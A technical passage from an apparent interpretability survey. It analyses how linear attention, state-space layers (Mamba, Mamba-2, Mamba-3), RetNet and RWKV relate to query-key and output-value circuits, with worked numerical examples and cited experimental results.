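The formula with G_t depends on leaving out both the feature map and the normaliser. Restoring the feature map weakens different parts of the analysis than restoring the normaliser does.

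| Property | Plain linear head | With a nonlinear feature map | With a normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix gives all scores | Yes | No | Yes, before division |
| Fixed output-value circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of the context | G_t | Sums of x_j φ(k_j)^T, different for each head | G_t and the sum of x_j |
| Output is a polynomial | Yes | Only if φ is one | No, a ratio of two polynomials |
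| A token's contribution is independent of other context tokens | Yes | Yes | No |

With a feature map, W_Q and W_K enter the score separately, through φ(W_Q x_t) · φ(W_K x_j), so their product can be misleading. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) found that, with existing feature maps, increasing the dot product of query and key could decrease the attention weight. The elu(x) + 1 map from the previous section can do this. For the query (2, −2), the key (1, 0) has a dot product of 2 and the key (0, −3) has one of 6. After the feature map, the first key scores 6.1 and the second 3.0, so ranking the keys by the query-key matrix alone would put them in the wrong order.

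Some feature maps disrupt this analysis less. Squaring the dot product, for instance, keeps the output a polynomial (of degree five), and the query-key matrix still determines every score. But squaring removes the sign of the original dot product.

A normaliser divides the whole output by the sum of the scores. This preserves the proportions between tokens, but each token's contribution again depends on the rest of the context. The normaliser also helps the analysis by fixing the sign of the output-value circuit, because multiplying the query-key circuit by −1 reverses both the scores and their sum, and the two changes cancel. If all the weights are also positive, as they are with elu(x) + 1, the eigenvalues of the output-value circuit can again serve as a test for copying.

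### Layer normalisation

Before a head reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The first and last steps are fixed linear operations, so one can fold them into W_Q, W_K and W_V. (Some versions also add a constant vector, which one can represent with an extra coordinate that always equals one.) This leaves a factor r_j at each position j, the reciprocal of the standard deviation.

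The formula for a linear head keeps its form, but the term x_j x_j^T in G_t is multiplied by r_j², because the key and the value each contribute one r_j, and the whole output is multiplied by r_t. In the first layer, r_j depends only on the token and its position, so the circuits can still be read as tables. In later layers, r_j depends on everything earlier layers have written at that position, and the output is no longer a polynomial in the original token vectors.

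One can restore the polynomial by recording these factors and holding them fixed, much as the transformer analysis holds attention patterns fixed. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a layer has only 2,048 such factors, while the attention patterns of 12 softmax heads contain about 25 million weights. Some models, including Riggs's, also normalise the queries and keys, and Riggs acknowledges that this step is not polynomial.

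The factor r_t has a different effect under softmax, where it multiplies the scores before the exponential. In the distractor example with scores multiplied by 10, the match receives about 2,980 times as much weight as each distractor. If r_t rises by 10%, that ratio increases to about 6,630. In the linear head, the same rise makes the whole output 10% larger, and the match still receives a third of the weight.

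## State-space duality: when a state-space layer is a form of attention

The layers of Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models (SSMs), which did not originate from attention. SSMs are a type of equation that engineers use for systems whose behaviour depends on past inputs. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that a restricted kind of SSM computes linear attention with decay, and they used this kind of SSM to build Mamba-2. Their result identifies which parts of such a layer act as queries, keys and values, and therefore where to look for its circuits.

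### The layer as a matrix

An SSM layer splits its input into channels and processes each one separately. State-space papers write x_t for the number that a channel receives at token t, so x_t in the next few formulas is a single number and not the residual stream. For each channel the layer keeps a vector h_t of N numbers:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t^T h_t

The N by N matrix A_t determines what happens to the state's old contents, the vector B_t determines where the new input goes, and the vector C_t determines what the layer reads out. A selective layer, the kind that Mamba introduced, computes all three from its input at each token. Older SSMs such as S4 use the same A, B and C at every token.

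If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives, after three tokens,

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

and in general

y_t = sum over j ≤ t of M_tj x_j, with M_tj = C_t^T A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1) B_j

When j = t, the product contains no A matrices, so the entry is C_t^T B_t. M is the channel's effective attention matrix, which later studies computed for trained Mamba models. Many implementations also add a multiple of x_t to the output, which changes only the diagonal of M.

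For any token s, inputs up to s can affect outputs from s onward only through the state h_s, which has N numbers. The block of M whose rows are those outputs and whose columns are those inputs therefore has rank at most N, however many tokens it covers. A lower-triangular matrix is N-semiseparable if every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most N. The whole matrix can have a higher rank. For example, an identity matrix with 1,000 rows has rank 1,000 but is 1-semiseparable, because each of those blocks contains at most one nonzero entry.

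Every SSM with a state of N numbers gives an N-semiseparable matrix, and every N-semiseparable matrix comes from such an SSM. *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the second claim by constructing suitable A, B and C.

### One number times the identity

Dao and Gu's special case sets A_t = a_t I, so that a single number shrinks the whole state. Numbers can move freely within a matrix product, which gives

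M_tj = (a_t a_(t-1) … a_(j+1)) (C_t^T B_j)

The first factor depends on the decays after token j, up to and including token t. The second is a dot product between a vector from t and a vector from j, as in attention. Put the first factors in a matrix L, stack the vectors C_t as the rows of Q and the vectors B_j as the rows of K, and let V hold the inputs of all channels that share these decays. Then

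Y = (L ∘ QK^T) V

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. This is attention without the softmax, with L in place of the usual mask of ones and zeros that hides future tokens. If every a_t equals 1, L is that usual mask and the layer is the plain linear head of the previous section.

| State-space layer | Attention |
|---|---|
| C_t | query q_t |
| B_t | key k_t |
| x_t, for all channels of a head | value v_t |
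| a_t … a_(j+1) | mask entry L_tj |
| h_t, for all channels of a head | state S_t, transposed |

The recurrence S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T and the masked table are thus two ways to compute the same function, and Dao and Gu call this state-space duality. In the released models the key also includes Mamba's step size Δ_t, a positive number computed at each token. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the decay as e^(Δ_t A), with A negative, and the term added to the state as Δ_t B_t x_t. Dao and Gu's B_t already contains the factor Δ_t.

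Mamba-2 computes its queries, keys and values with parallel projections of the residual stream, as a transformer does. The original Mamba first projects the stream to the channels x, applies a short convolution, and then computes B and C from the result. Its key matrix is therefore a product of two matrices with a convolution between them.

Even in Mamba-2, the fixed query-key matrix is only approximate, because the layer applies the Swish function, x times the sigmoid of x, to B and C. Swish acts as a feature map, so the product W_Q^T W_K no longer gives the scores, as explained in the previous section. Swish hardly seems necessary, since perplexity in Dao and Gu's comparison was 11.66 with it and 11.58 without any activation. They suggest that removing it may be simpler, though they did not test this extensively.

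### Three tokens with decay

We reuse the keys and values from the earlier three-token example and add decays a_2 = 0.5 and a_3 = 0.8. The first token needs no decay because the state before it is zero.

| Token | Decay | Key | Value | Query | State after the token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.8, 4) | 1.8 |

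The table shows the recurrent computation. At token 3, for example, the layer multiplies the state (1, 5) by 0.8, adds the new key times its value, and takes the dot product of the result with the query.

For the attention route, one needs the mask and the scores:

| Row | L | QK^T | L ∘ QK^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
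| 3 | (0.4, 0.8, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.4, 0, 1) |

Multiplying the last column by the values (2, 5, 1) gives the outputs 2, 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6, and 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 1.8. Without decay, the third output was 3.

The 0.4 in L is 0.5 × 0.8, since the first token's contribution has decayed twice. In the block formed by rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2, the lower row (0.4, 0.8) is 0.8 times the upper row (0.5, 1), so the block has rank one. The same holds for every block on or below the diagonal of L, which makes it 1-semiseparable. In words, the decay at token 3 weakens everything already stored by the same factor, whatever the query is looking for. (How this changes the reading of a query-key circuit is the subject of the next section.)

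### What the converse proves

Dao and Gu also prove a result in the opposite direction, which they summarise by saying that any kernel attention with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM. The theorem itself has narrower conditions. It covers layers of the form (L ∘ QK^T)V, in which queries and keys have finitely many features and L allows multiplication in less than quadratic time. It also assumes that multiplying by L is an autoregressive process of bounded order. This means that for some fixed k, each output is a combination of the current input and the last k outputs:

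y_t = μ_t x_t + ℓ_t1 y_(t-1) + … + ℓ_tk y_(t-k)

Under these conditions L must be semiseparable, and the paper shows that it is an SSM with at most k + 1 state numbers. A rule that depends only on its last k outputs can use those outputs as its state. This argument needs only k numbers, one fewer than the paper's bound. The rank of an entry-by-entry product of two matrices is at most the product of their ranks, so with N features the complete layer is an SSM with at most N times as many state numbers as L.

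Some layers that take little compute to run do not meet the condition. One example is a mask that returns each input unchanged, except that the last output also includes the first input. Two state numbers are enough to compute this, one for the first input and one for the current input. But when the mask is written as an autoregressive process, the last output depends on the first output, so k must grow with the length of the text. The matrix is still semiseparable, so the example does not contradict the informal summary, but the theorem does not cover it.

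The theorem does not cover softmax attention either, because softmax's exponential scores need infinitely many features. Dao and Gu write that their framework "does not generalize standard softmax attention". They describe their title, *Transformers are SSMs*, as a homage to *Transformers are RNNs*.

### Why fixed B and C leave nothing to match

In a time-invariant SSM such as S4, the general formula becomes

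M_tj = C^T A^(t-j) B

In a time-invariant SSM, the entry of M in row t and column j depends only on the distance between t and j. Replacing every word of the text would leave M unchanged, so the layer computes a convolution, a fixed weighting of the past by distance. One can still call C a query and B a key, but they are constants, so their product doesn't measure which tokens match. Dao and Gu accordingly write that time-invariant SSMs are "not directly related to attention". The projections into and out of the layer still form an output-value circuit. Such a layer can do what a previous-token head does, but it can't perform the matching step of an induction head.

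Content-based matching requires both B and C to vary with the text. If only B varied, the weight could depend on the token being read, at position j, but not on the token at the current position t. If only C varied, the reverse would hold. The decay can stay fixed. RetNet, a recurrent model from 2023, computes queries and keys from the tokens but uses a constant decay γ, so that L_tj = γ^(t-j). Its query-key circuit is as content-based as that of plain linear attention. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) treats RetNet as another case of masked attention.

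### One query-key product, many heads

In the transformers of the first section, each head has its own query-key circuit and its own output-value circuit, so it makes sense to study one head at a time. The original Mamba instead computes one B and one C per token and uses them for all channels, while each channel has its own decay. In attention terms, each channel is a head, and all heads share one query and one key. Mamba-2 groups the channels into larger heads, usually with 64 or 128 channels per head, and gives each head one decay. By default, all heads still share the same B and C.

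The difference is large even in small models. The table compares layers that read from a 768-dimensional residual stream, which the default Mamba and Mamba-2 layers expand to 1,536 channels.

| | Softmax transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key products per layer | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective attention matrices per layer | 12 | 1,536 | 24 |
| Value channels per matrix | 64 | 1 | 64 |
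| Decay | None | Separate for each channel and state coordinate | One per head |

A question such as "which head matches names?" therefore has no good answer in a Mamba-2 layer of this kind. All 24 heads share the same query-key product and differ only in their decays and values. If that product is zero for a past token, no head in the layer reads the token from the state at that step. Two heads with equal decays at every token would have identical patterns and would amount to one head with 128 value channels. The output-value circuit can still be analyzed separately for each head.

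Larger models may use several groups of heads, each with its own B and C, partly because this makes it easier to split a layer across GPUs. The group is then the right unit for query-key analysis, so counting circuits requires knowing the number of groups.

Dao and Gu tested which projections heads should share, using models of about 126 million parameters. Sharing queries and keys but keeping separate values gave a perplexity of 11.66. Sharing keys and values, as multi-query attention does in many transformers, gave 12.62, and separate queries, keys and values for every head gave 12.06. All the models had the same total state size per layer, but separate projections use more parameters, so the model with no sharing had 15 layers instead of 24. The comparison shows which design works best for a given number of parameters, but does not show that a single query-key product is as flexible as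 24 separate ones.

### What Mamba-2 gave up for speed

In the original Mamba, A_t is diagonal, so each of the N state coordinates decays at its own rate. One channel can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. Mamba-2 requires all coordinates of a head to decay at the same rate. *TIDES* (2026), which compares the members of the Mamba family, describes this single decay rate per head as the tradeoff for the faster algorithm. Dao and Gu say it slightly decreases expressive power.

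In return, all coordinates share one mask. The layer can then use the chunked schedule described earlier, whose matrix multiplications run on dedicated GPU hardware. Dao and Gu report that this schedule runs 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's method. It becomes faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens and is 6 times as fast at 16,000. It also allows a state at least 8 times as large as Mamba's with little slowdown. These figures are for the core layer, and a complete Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts because half of a transformer's layers are MLPs, which run efficiently.

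Mamba-2 was not obviously worse than Mamba on benchmarks. With about 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 reached a perplexity of 6.09 and Mamba 6.22, and their average accuracies on a set of standard tasks were 60.2% and 59.9%. Mamba-2 did much better on a test of recalling many key-value pairs, even with the same state size, and Dao and Gu were not sure why. But Mamba-2 also changed the projections and added a normalisation step, so these results don't isolate the effect of the simpler decay. Lahoti and colleagues, including Dao and Gu, later wrote that Mamba-2 had sacrificed some expressivity and performs worse than Mamba when both use the same resources at inference.

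### Diagonal layers

If each coordinate n has its own decay, the decays no longer come out of the dot product as one factor:

M_tj = sum over n of C_(t,n) B_(j,n) (a_(t,n) … a_(j+1,n))

Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sum of N masked attentions, one per coordinate. Each has its own mask, and its queries and keys are single numbers. Computing the sum as a recurrence takes the same order of work as computing the layer with one shared decay. The layer still has a dual form in this sense, but it no longer has a single table of scores QK^T to inspect. Dao and Gu had already noted that the quadratic form of a diagonal SSM "loses its attention-like interpretation".

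As long as no decay is exactly zero, a rearrangement restores the single table. Let p_(t,n) be the product of all decays of coordinate n up to token t. The decay between j and t is then p_(t,n) / p_(j,n), and

M_tj = sum over n of (C_(t,n) p_(t,n)) (B_(j,n) / p_(j,n))

This is linear attention with new queries and keys and no decay. Mamba's decays are exponentials, which never reach zero, so in theory every Mamba channel has this form. The form is of little practical use, though, because p can become too small to divide by in 32-bit arithmetic. With a decay of 0.9 at each token, p falls to about 3 × 10^-92 after 2,000 tokens.

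The new query and key each depend on every token so far, which is a more serious problem for circuit analysis. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) separates changes of coordinates that are the same for every text from those that depend on the preceding tokens. Only the first kind preserves the link between a key and the token (or short window of tokens) from which the layer computed it, and a matrix can compare one token with another only if that link holds.

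Layers whose decays can reach zero may have no single-mask form with N features. Hu and colleagues give an exact condition for this form. They call a column of M new if, from its diagonal entry downward, it is not a weighted sum of the earlier columns cut to the same rows. An SSM has the single-mask form exactly when all nonzero entries of M lie in blocks along the diagonal, each with at most N new columns. For example, a four-token matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s just below it has three new columns. A diagonal layer with two coordinates can produce this matrix by resetting the coordinates in turn, but a layer with two coordinates and one shared decay cannot. The earlier mask, which adds the first input to the last output, fails the condition for any fixed N once the text is long enough.

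Separate decays have one advantage for interpretation. With a shared decay and no activation function, the state coordinates are as arbitrary as the key coordinates of a softmax head. If the coordinates decay at different rates, mixing them would destroy the diagonal form, so one can only reorder or rescale them. A claim about "the slowly decaying third coordinate" then refers to a real property of the layer.

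### Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues designed Mamba-3 to recover some of the lost expressiveness without giving up the fast algorithm. It keeps a dual form but changes both the mask and the scores.

The mask changes because each update now writes the previous token's input as well as the current one:

h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t

α_t is the decay, and a number λ_t between 0 and 1, computed from the text, splits the write: γ_t = λ_t Δ_t and β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t. Setting λ_t = 1 gives Mamba-2's update. With λ_t = 0.5, a step size of 1 and the decays from the three-token example, the rows of the mask are (0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.5). Only the diagonal differs from the earlier mask, because a token gets half weight at its own position and its full decayed weight from the next position on. The layer is still (L ∘ QK^T)V, but L is now 2-semiseparable.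 Lahoti and colleagues were able to drop the short convolution because this update mixes neighbouring tokens and they also added constants to B and C.

The scores change because the state is complex-valued. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate the state as well as shrink it, and Lahoti and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rotary position embeddings with angles that depend on the text. If R_tj is the rotation accumulated after token j up to token t, the score becomes

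q_t^T R_tj k_j

In a transformer, R_tj depends only on the distance between the tokens, whereas in Mamba-3 it can differ between pairs at the same distance, depending on the tokens in between. Rotations preserve length, so one can fold them into the queries and keys without the numerical problems that decays cause.

Rotation lets the layer track information that it could not track with decay alone. For example, the layer can track whether a text has contained an odd or even number of 1s by rotating the state half a circle at each 1, which flips the state's sign. Multiplying by a decay between 0 and 1 cannot flip the sign. On synthetic tasks of this type, Mamba-3 was almost perfect, while Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than guessing.

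A third, optional change is to make B_t and C_t matrices with several columns, so that each token adds a sum of several outer products to the state. In the dual form of this multi-input, multi-output version, each pair of positions has a small table of scores instead of the single score in Mamba-2. At 1.5 billion parameters, this version scored 1.9 percentage points higher than Mamba-2 on average across language tasks.

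It is unclear how much restoring Mamba's separate decays would help. Rochau combined them with Mamba-3's rotations and two-token writes in language models of about 500 million parameters. The combination beat Mamba and Mamba-2 after 2 billion tokens of training, but the best version remained slightly behind Mamba-3 after 10 billion. Rochau trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

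### Where the masks end

Rochau also gives a test for which recurrent layers can be written using masks with scalar entries, without making the queries and keys depend on the whole preceding text. The test is whether one fixed change of coordinates makes the matrices A_t diagonal for every token and every text. This is possible exactly when each A_t is diagonalizable and any two of them commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. All three Mamba models pass, if complex numbers are allowed, and so do RetNet and gated linear attention.

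Layers that mix state coordinates within small blocks generally fail the test. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) writes them as "block attention", in which a small matrix replaces each decay factor. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also fail, because their matrices at different tokens usually do not commute. One token's influence on another then depends on the order of the updates between them, which a table of decay factors cannot express.

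## Input-dependent decay and the loss of a fixed query-key matrix

A plain linear head scores every pair of tokens with one matrix, W_Q^T W_K. Most recurrent layers also shrink the old state at each token. A head with a single decay still has this matrix, although it is much less informative if the decay depends on the text. When each key coordinate has its own decay, the head no longer has one query-key matrix.

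### A constant decay

RetNet's decay is the same number γ at every token, so position t reads position j with the weight

γ^(t-j) x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

The query-key circuit is the same as without decay, and the distance between the tokens contributes a separate factor. With γ = 0.97, for example, a match counts half as much after about 23 tokens, whatever those tokens are. One can read the circuit from the weight files and correct for distance afterward. (RetNet also rotates queries and keys according to position, so it strictly has one query-key matrix per distance, like a transformer with rotary position embeddings.)

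### One decay per head, computed from the text

Mamba-2 computes a new decay a_t for each head at every token. Leaving aside its convolution, activation function and output gate, the head's output is still

(W_O W_V) G_t (W_K^T W_Q) x_t

but the summary of the context now follows its own recurrence:

G_t = a_t G_(t-1) + x_t x_t^T

Multiplying this equation by W_V on the left and W_K^T on the right recovers the state update, S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T. Both circuits are therefore fixed matrices, as in the plain head. Each head needs its own G_t because the heads have different decays.

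The weight with which t reads j is

(a_t a_(t-1) … a_(j+1)) x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

and the factor in front depends on every token after j. Suppose that a head's query-key circuit matches each name with earlier mentions of the same name, and that its decay falls to 0.01 at every full stop. From the circuit alone, one would expect the head to find earlier mentions anywhere in the text. In practice it would find those in the current sentence, because a mention in the previous sentence has at most 1% of its original weight.

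A description of the head therefore needs the decay as well as the two circuits. In Mamba-2 this third part is small. The decay depends on the residual stream through a single dot product:

a_t = e^(Δ_t A), Δ_t = softplus(w · x_t + b)

Here w is a learned vector, A is a learned negative number, b is a learned bias, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), which keeps the step size Δ_t positive. In a one-layer model, one could list a head's decay for every token in the vocabulary. This would take about 50,000 numbers, compared with 2.5 billion for the full table of each circuit. In a deeper model, an earlier head can change a later head's decay by writing along w, which adds another kind of composition to the Q-, K- and V-composition of transformers.

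Because the decay is an exponential, the output is no longer a polynomial in the token vectors. If we record the decays and hold them fixed, the output is a polynomial again, as it was when we did the same with the layer normalisation factors. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a Mamba-2 layer with 24 heads has 49,152 decays to record, far fewer than the attention weights of a softmax layer.

### Comparing two weights

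The sharpest difference from softmax attention appears when one compares the weights on two earlier tokens, i and j. In a softmax head, both weights have the same denominator, so it cancels:

A_ti / A_tj = exp(q_t · k_i − q_t · k_j)

If the layer's inputs at i, j and t stay the same, nothing elsewhere in the text can change this ratio. This makes a softmax head's query-key table useful on its own. The difference between two entries for the same query determines how much more attention one token receives than the other in any text that contains both. (With rotary positions, the distances also matter.)

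With one decay per head, and i earlier than j, the ratio is

(q_t · k_i) / (q_t · k_j) × a_(i+1) a_(i+2) … a_j

The decays after j cancel in the ratio of the two tokens' weights, but those after i and up to j remain. If the two keys match the query equally well and there are five such decays, each 0.9, the earlier token has 59% of the later token's weight. If one intermediate token changes so that its decay is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the figure drops to 6.6%, although the query and both keys are the same as before. As in plain linear attention, a longer query vector would not change the ratio.

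Running this test on a trained model requires changing the layer's input at a single position while holding its other inputs fixed. Replacing a word in the text does this only in the first layer, and only if there is no convolution. In later layers, the replacement may also change the inputs at j and t, which happens in transformers too.

RetNet passes the test because its extra factor, γ^(j-i), depends only on distance.

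### One decay per key coordinate

Gated linear attention and RWKV-6 compute a separate decay for each key coordinate. Let D_tj be the vector whose n-th entry is the product of coordinate n's decays after j, up to and including t. The weight then becomes

sum over n of q_(t,n) D_(tj,n) k_(j,n) = x_t^T [W_Q^T diag(D_tj) W_K] x_j

where diag(D_tj) is the matrix with D_tj on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands between W_Q^T and W_K, so each pair of positions has its own query-key matrix. With rotary positions, all pairs at the same distance share a matrix that one can calculate from the weights. Here, the matrix depends on the text between the two positions.

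The plain product W_Q^T W_K can then be misleading. For example, suppose the query is (1, 1) and the two coordinates have decayed to 0.81 and 0.25.

| Key | Score without decay | Score after decay to (0.81, 0.25) | Score after decay to (0.25, 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1.31 | 1.87 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.62 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 1.93 | −0.87 |

In the third column, the order of the keys has reversed, and the last key's score has risen because the decay removed most of a negative term. In the fourth column, that key's score is negative. One decay per head can't produce any of these changes because it multiplies all three scores by the same positive number.

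The ratio of two weights now also depends on later tokens. Suppose the keys at i and j are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and have equal weight for the query (1, 1). If a later token applies decays of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two key dimensions, the weight at i becomes nine times the weight at j.

The original Mamba is more constrained. Each of its channels has a decay for every state coordinate, but the channel has only one step size per token, so coordinate n decays by e^(Δ_t A_n). Over several tokens, the step sizes add up. If τ is their sum after j and up to t, then

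D_(tj,n) = e^(τ A_n)

A channel's query-key matrices therefore differ only in a single parameter, τ. They resemble the matrices of a rotary transformer, with τ in place of the distance in tokens. Gated linear attention and RWKV-6 are not restricted in this way, because each coordinate's decay can vary from token to token separately from the others.

### Splitting the head into smaller ones

Fixed matrices return if one treats each key coordinate as a head of its own. Let w_(Q,n) and w_(K,n) be the n-th rows of W_Q and W_K, written as column vectors. Then

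W_Q^T diag(D_tj) W_K = sum over n of D_(tj,n) w_(Q,n) w_(K,n)^T

Each term has a fixed query-key matrix of rank one and a single decay at each token, like a small Mamba-2 head. All the terms share the original head's output-value circuit. Together, the terms form the sum of masked attentions that Hu and colleagues described for diagonal state-space layers.

The drawback is the large number of units. A head with 64 key dimensions becomes 64 units, so a layer with 12 such heads becomes 768. In the original Mamba, a layer with 1,536 channels and 16 state coordinates per channel has 24,576 units. These have only 16 distinct query-key matrices, because all channels share B and C, but each matrix occurs with 1,536 different decays.

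A rank-one unit multiplies one number computed from the current token by one number computed from an earlier token. This can be enough to detect, for example, that both tokens are plural nouns. Matching each token in a large vocabulary with itself takes many directions, so many units would share that task, and none of them would look like a matching head. Large positive and negative terms can also cancel, so a unit's size doesn't reliably indicate its importance. If some coordinates decay almost identically on the texts of interest, one can group them into units of higher rank.

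The table compares the kinds of decay, again leaving out convolutions, activation functions and RetNet's rotation. In the last column, i is earlier than j.

| Layer | Query-key matrix for t and j | Besides i, j and t, the ratio of the weights on i and j depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | W_Q^T W_K | Nothing |
| One constant decay (RetNet) | γ^(t-j) W_Q^T W_K | The distance from i to j |
| One computed decay (Mamba-2) | (a_t … a_(j+1)) W_Q^T W_K | The tokens between i and j |
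| A computed decay per coordinate (gated linear attention, RWKV-6) | W_Q^T diag(D_tj) W_K | All tokens between i and t |

### From RWKV-4 to RWKV-6

The RWKV models reached the last row of this table in stages. The wiki of the RWKV project explains the four letters as receptance, which controls how much past information comes through, a decay called the weight, and the key and value. There is no query among them. In RWKV-4, one channel computes

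sigmoid(r_t) × [sum over j < t of e^(k_j − (t−1−j)w) v_j + e^(u + k_t) v_t] / [the same sum without the values]

Every symbol here stands for a single number. The decay rate w and the bonus u for the current token are learned constants. Full Stack Deep Learning, a teaching site, notes that these exponentials resemble softmax normalisation when the model processes a text in parallel, and a multiplicative decay when it runs as a recurrence.

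The exponent for an earlier token depends on that token's key and its distance from the current token, but on nothing computed from the current token itself. The receptance r_t multiplies the average after the channel has computed it, so it can reduce the whole output but can't move weight from one past token to another. RWKV-4 therefore has no query-key circuit in the usual sense. Each channel's table has a single row that applies to every query token, instead of the separate row for each query token that a softmax head has.

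RWKV-4 passes the ratio test because the ratio of two past weights, e^(k_i − k_j − (j−i)w), does not depend on t. Passing the test evidently does not mean that a layer can match tokens by content.

RWKV-5 gave each head a matrix-valued state and multiplied it by the receptance, which made the receptance a query. The decays were still learned constants, one for each key coordinate, so the model has one query-key matrix for each distance, and all of these matrices can be calculated from the weights.

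RWKV-6 made the decays depend on the text. Its model code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models, adds a low-rank function of the input to a learned base value. candle-mi, a library for interpretability research, shows the remaining step, in which the decay is exp(−exp(·)) of the result and so always lies between 0 and 1. The series thus gained content-based matching in RWKV-5 and lost matrices that one can calculate without the text in RWKV-6. (RWKV-7 also changes how the state is written, using a form of the delta rule.)

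RWKV-6 reads the state before applying the current token's decay, and gives the current token a learned bonus instead. The exact weight for an earlier token is therefore

sum over n of r_(t,n) k_(j,n) d_(j+1,n) … d_(t−1,n)

where d_(s,n) is the decay of coordinate n at token s.

### A derivation that moves the decay too far

Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, derives an effective attention matrix for RWKV-6. The paper asks whether language models handle software tests better when the tests stand next to the function they check. Its derivation begins with a separate decay for each channel, but the final weight is

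D(t,j) (r_t · k_j)

with the decay outside the dot product. This step is valid only if all key coordinates of the head decay equally, as in Mamba-2. With the query (1, 1) and decays of 0.9 and 0.1, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same dot product with the query but should receive weights of 0.9 and 0.1. No single factor can produce both.

In the RWKV-6 update that candle-mi implements, the decays act on the key coordinates. If they acted on the value coordinates instead, the dot product would remain intact and the head would keep its query-key circuit. Its output-value circuit would no longer be fixed, and would become W_O diag(D_tj) W_V.

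The mistake may be only in the written derivation. Jacopin says that the code calculates the cumulative decay channel by channel. candle-mi correctly places the decay inside the sum, and its *Roadmap* (2026) describes the library as building on experience with plip-rs, the toolkit used in the paper. But candle-mi is a later library, so its code does not establish how plip-rs produced the published numbers.

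Both the derivation and candle-mi then set negative weights to zero and rescale each row to add up to one, which makes the result look like a softmax pattern. This can hide strong negative effects. For example, raw weights of 3, −2.8 and 1 become 75%, 0% and 25%, so the token with the second-largest influence disappears.

Jacopin's main result for RWKV-6 uses this matrix. At layer 14, the markers that begin Python tests placed 6.43% of their weight on the function's tokens, compared with 2.17% for the markers of Rust tests, which are in a separate block. Another experiment, which does not use the matrix, prevented the markers from writing to the state. This changed the model's predictions about twice as much for Python as for Rust, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.060).

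### How the step size couples writing and forgetting

Mamba and Mamba-2 use the same step size in the decay and in the write, so a token that writes more also erases more of the old state. For A = −1, the numbers are:

| Step size | Old state retained | Factor on the new write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 |

With a step size of zero, the layer skips the token, which leaves no trace in the state.

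The key and value can partly undo this coupling. A token with a step size of 0.1 can still write at full strength if the product of its key and value is ten times as large, and a token whose value is close to zero can erase the state without writing much. The constant A also differs between heads, and a head with A = −0.01 retains 99% of its state at a step size of 1. RWKV-6 does not have this coupling, because it adds the product of key and value to the state at full strength whatever the decay.

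The coupling affects comparisons between the weights on two tokens because the later token's step size changes both weights. With A = −1, raising Δ_j from 1 to 2 doubles the weight on token j and shrinks the weight on every earlier token by a further factor of 2.7, so an earlier token's weight relative to j becomes 5.4 times smaller. If changing a step size alters a model's predictions, one therefore can't tell whether the write or the decay was responsible. Changing Δ only in the write or only in the decay would separate the two effects.

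### Large step sizes at boundary tokens

Many softmax heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studies a related pattern in Mamba models called a state sink, in which step sizes are unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. Softmax sinks arise because the attention weights must add up to one, so unneeded attention has to go somewhere, but Mamba has no such requirement.

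Jiang and Zhang measured each head's step-size input (the value before softplus) at several kinds of boundary token and subtracted the head's average at ordinary tokens. They classed a head as a specialist for the opening marker if the difference exceeded 0.5 for that marker and for no other kind. This selected 251 of the 3,072 heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and 254 of the 5,120 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter version. In the original Mamba, they classified channels instead.

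They then intervened on the specialists in all layers at once and measured the change in loss on 30 documents, over the first eight tokens after the marker and at positions where the next token was a newline. Losses are in nats, so an increase of one nat means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens falls to about 37% of its former value.

| Model | Target | Step-size input set to zero | Step size set to its median | Output suppressed |
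|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.3B | First eight tokens | +0.10 | +0.09 | +1.49 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Newlines | −0.08 | −0.03 | +3.74 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | First eight tokens | +0.03 | +0.03 | +1.73 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Newlines | +0.16 | +0.16 | +7.32 |

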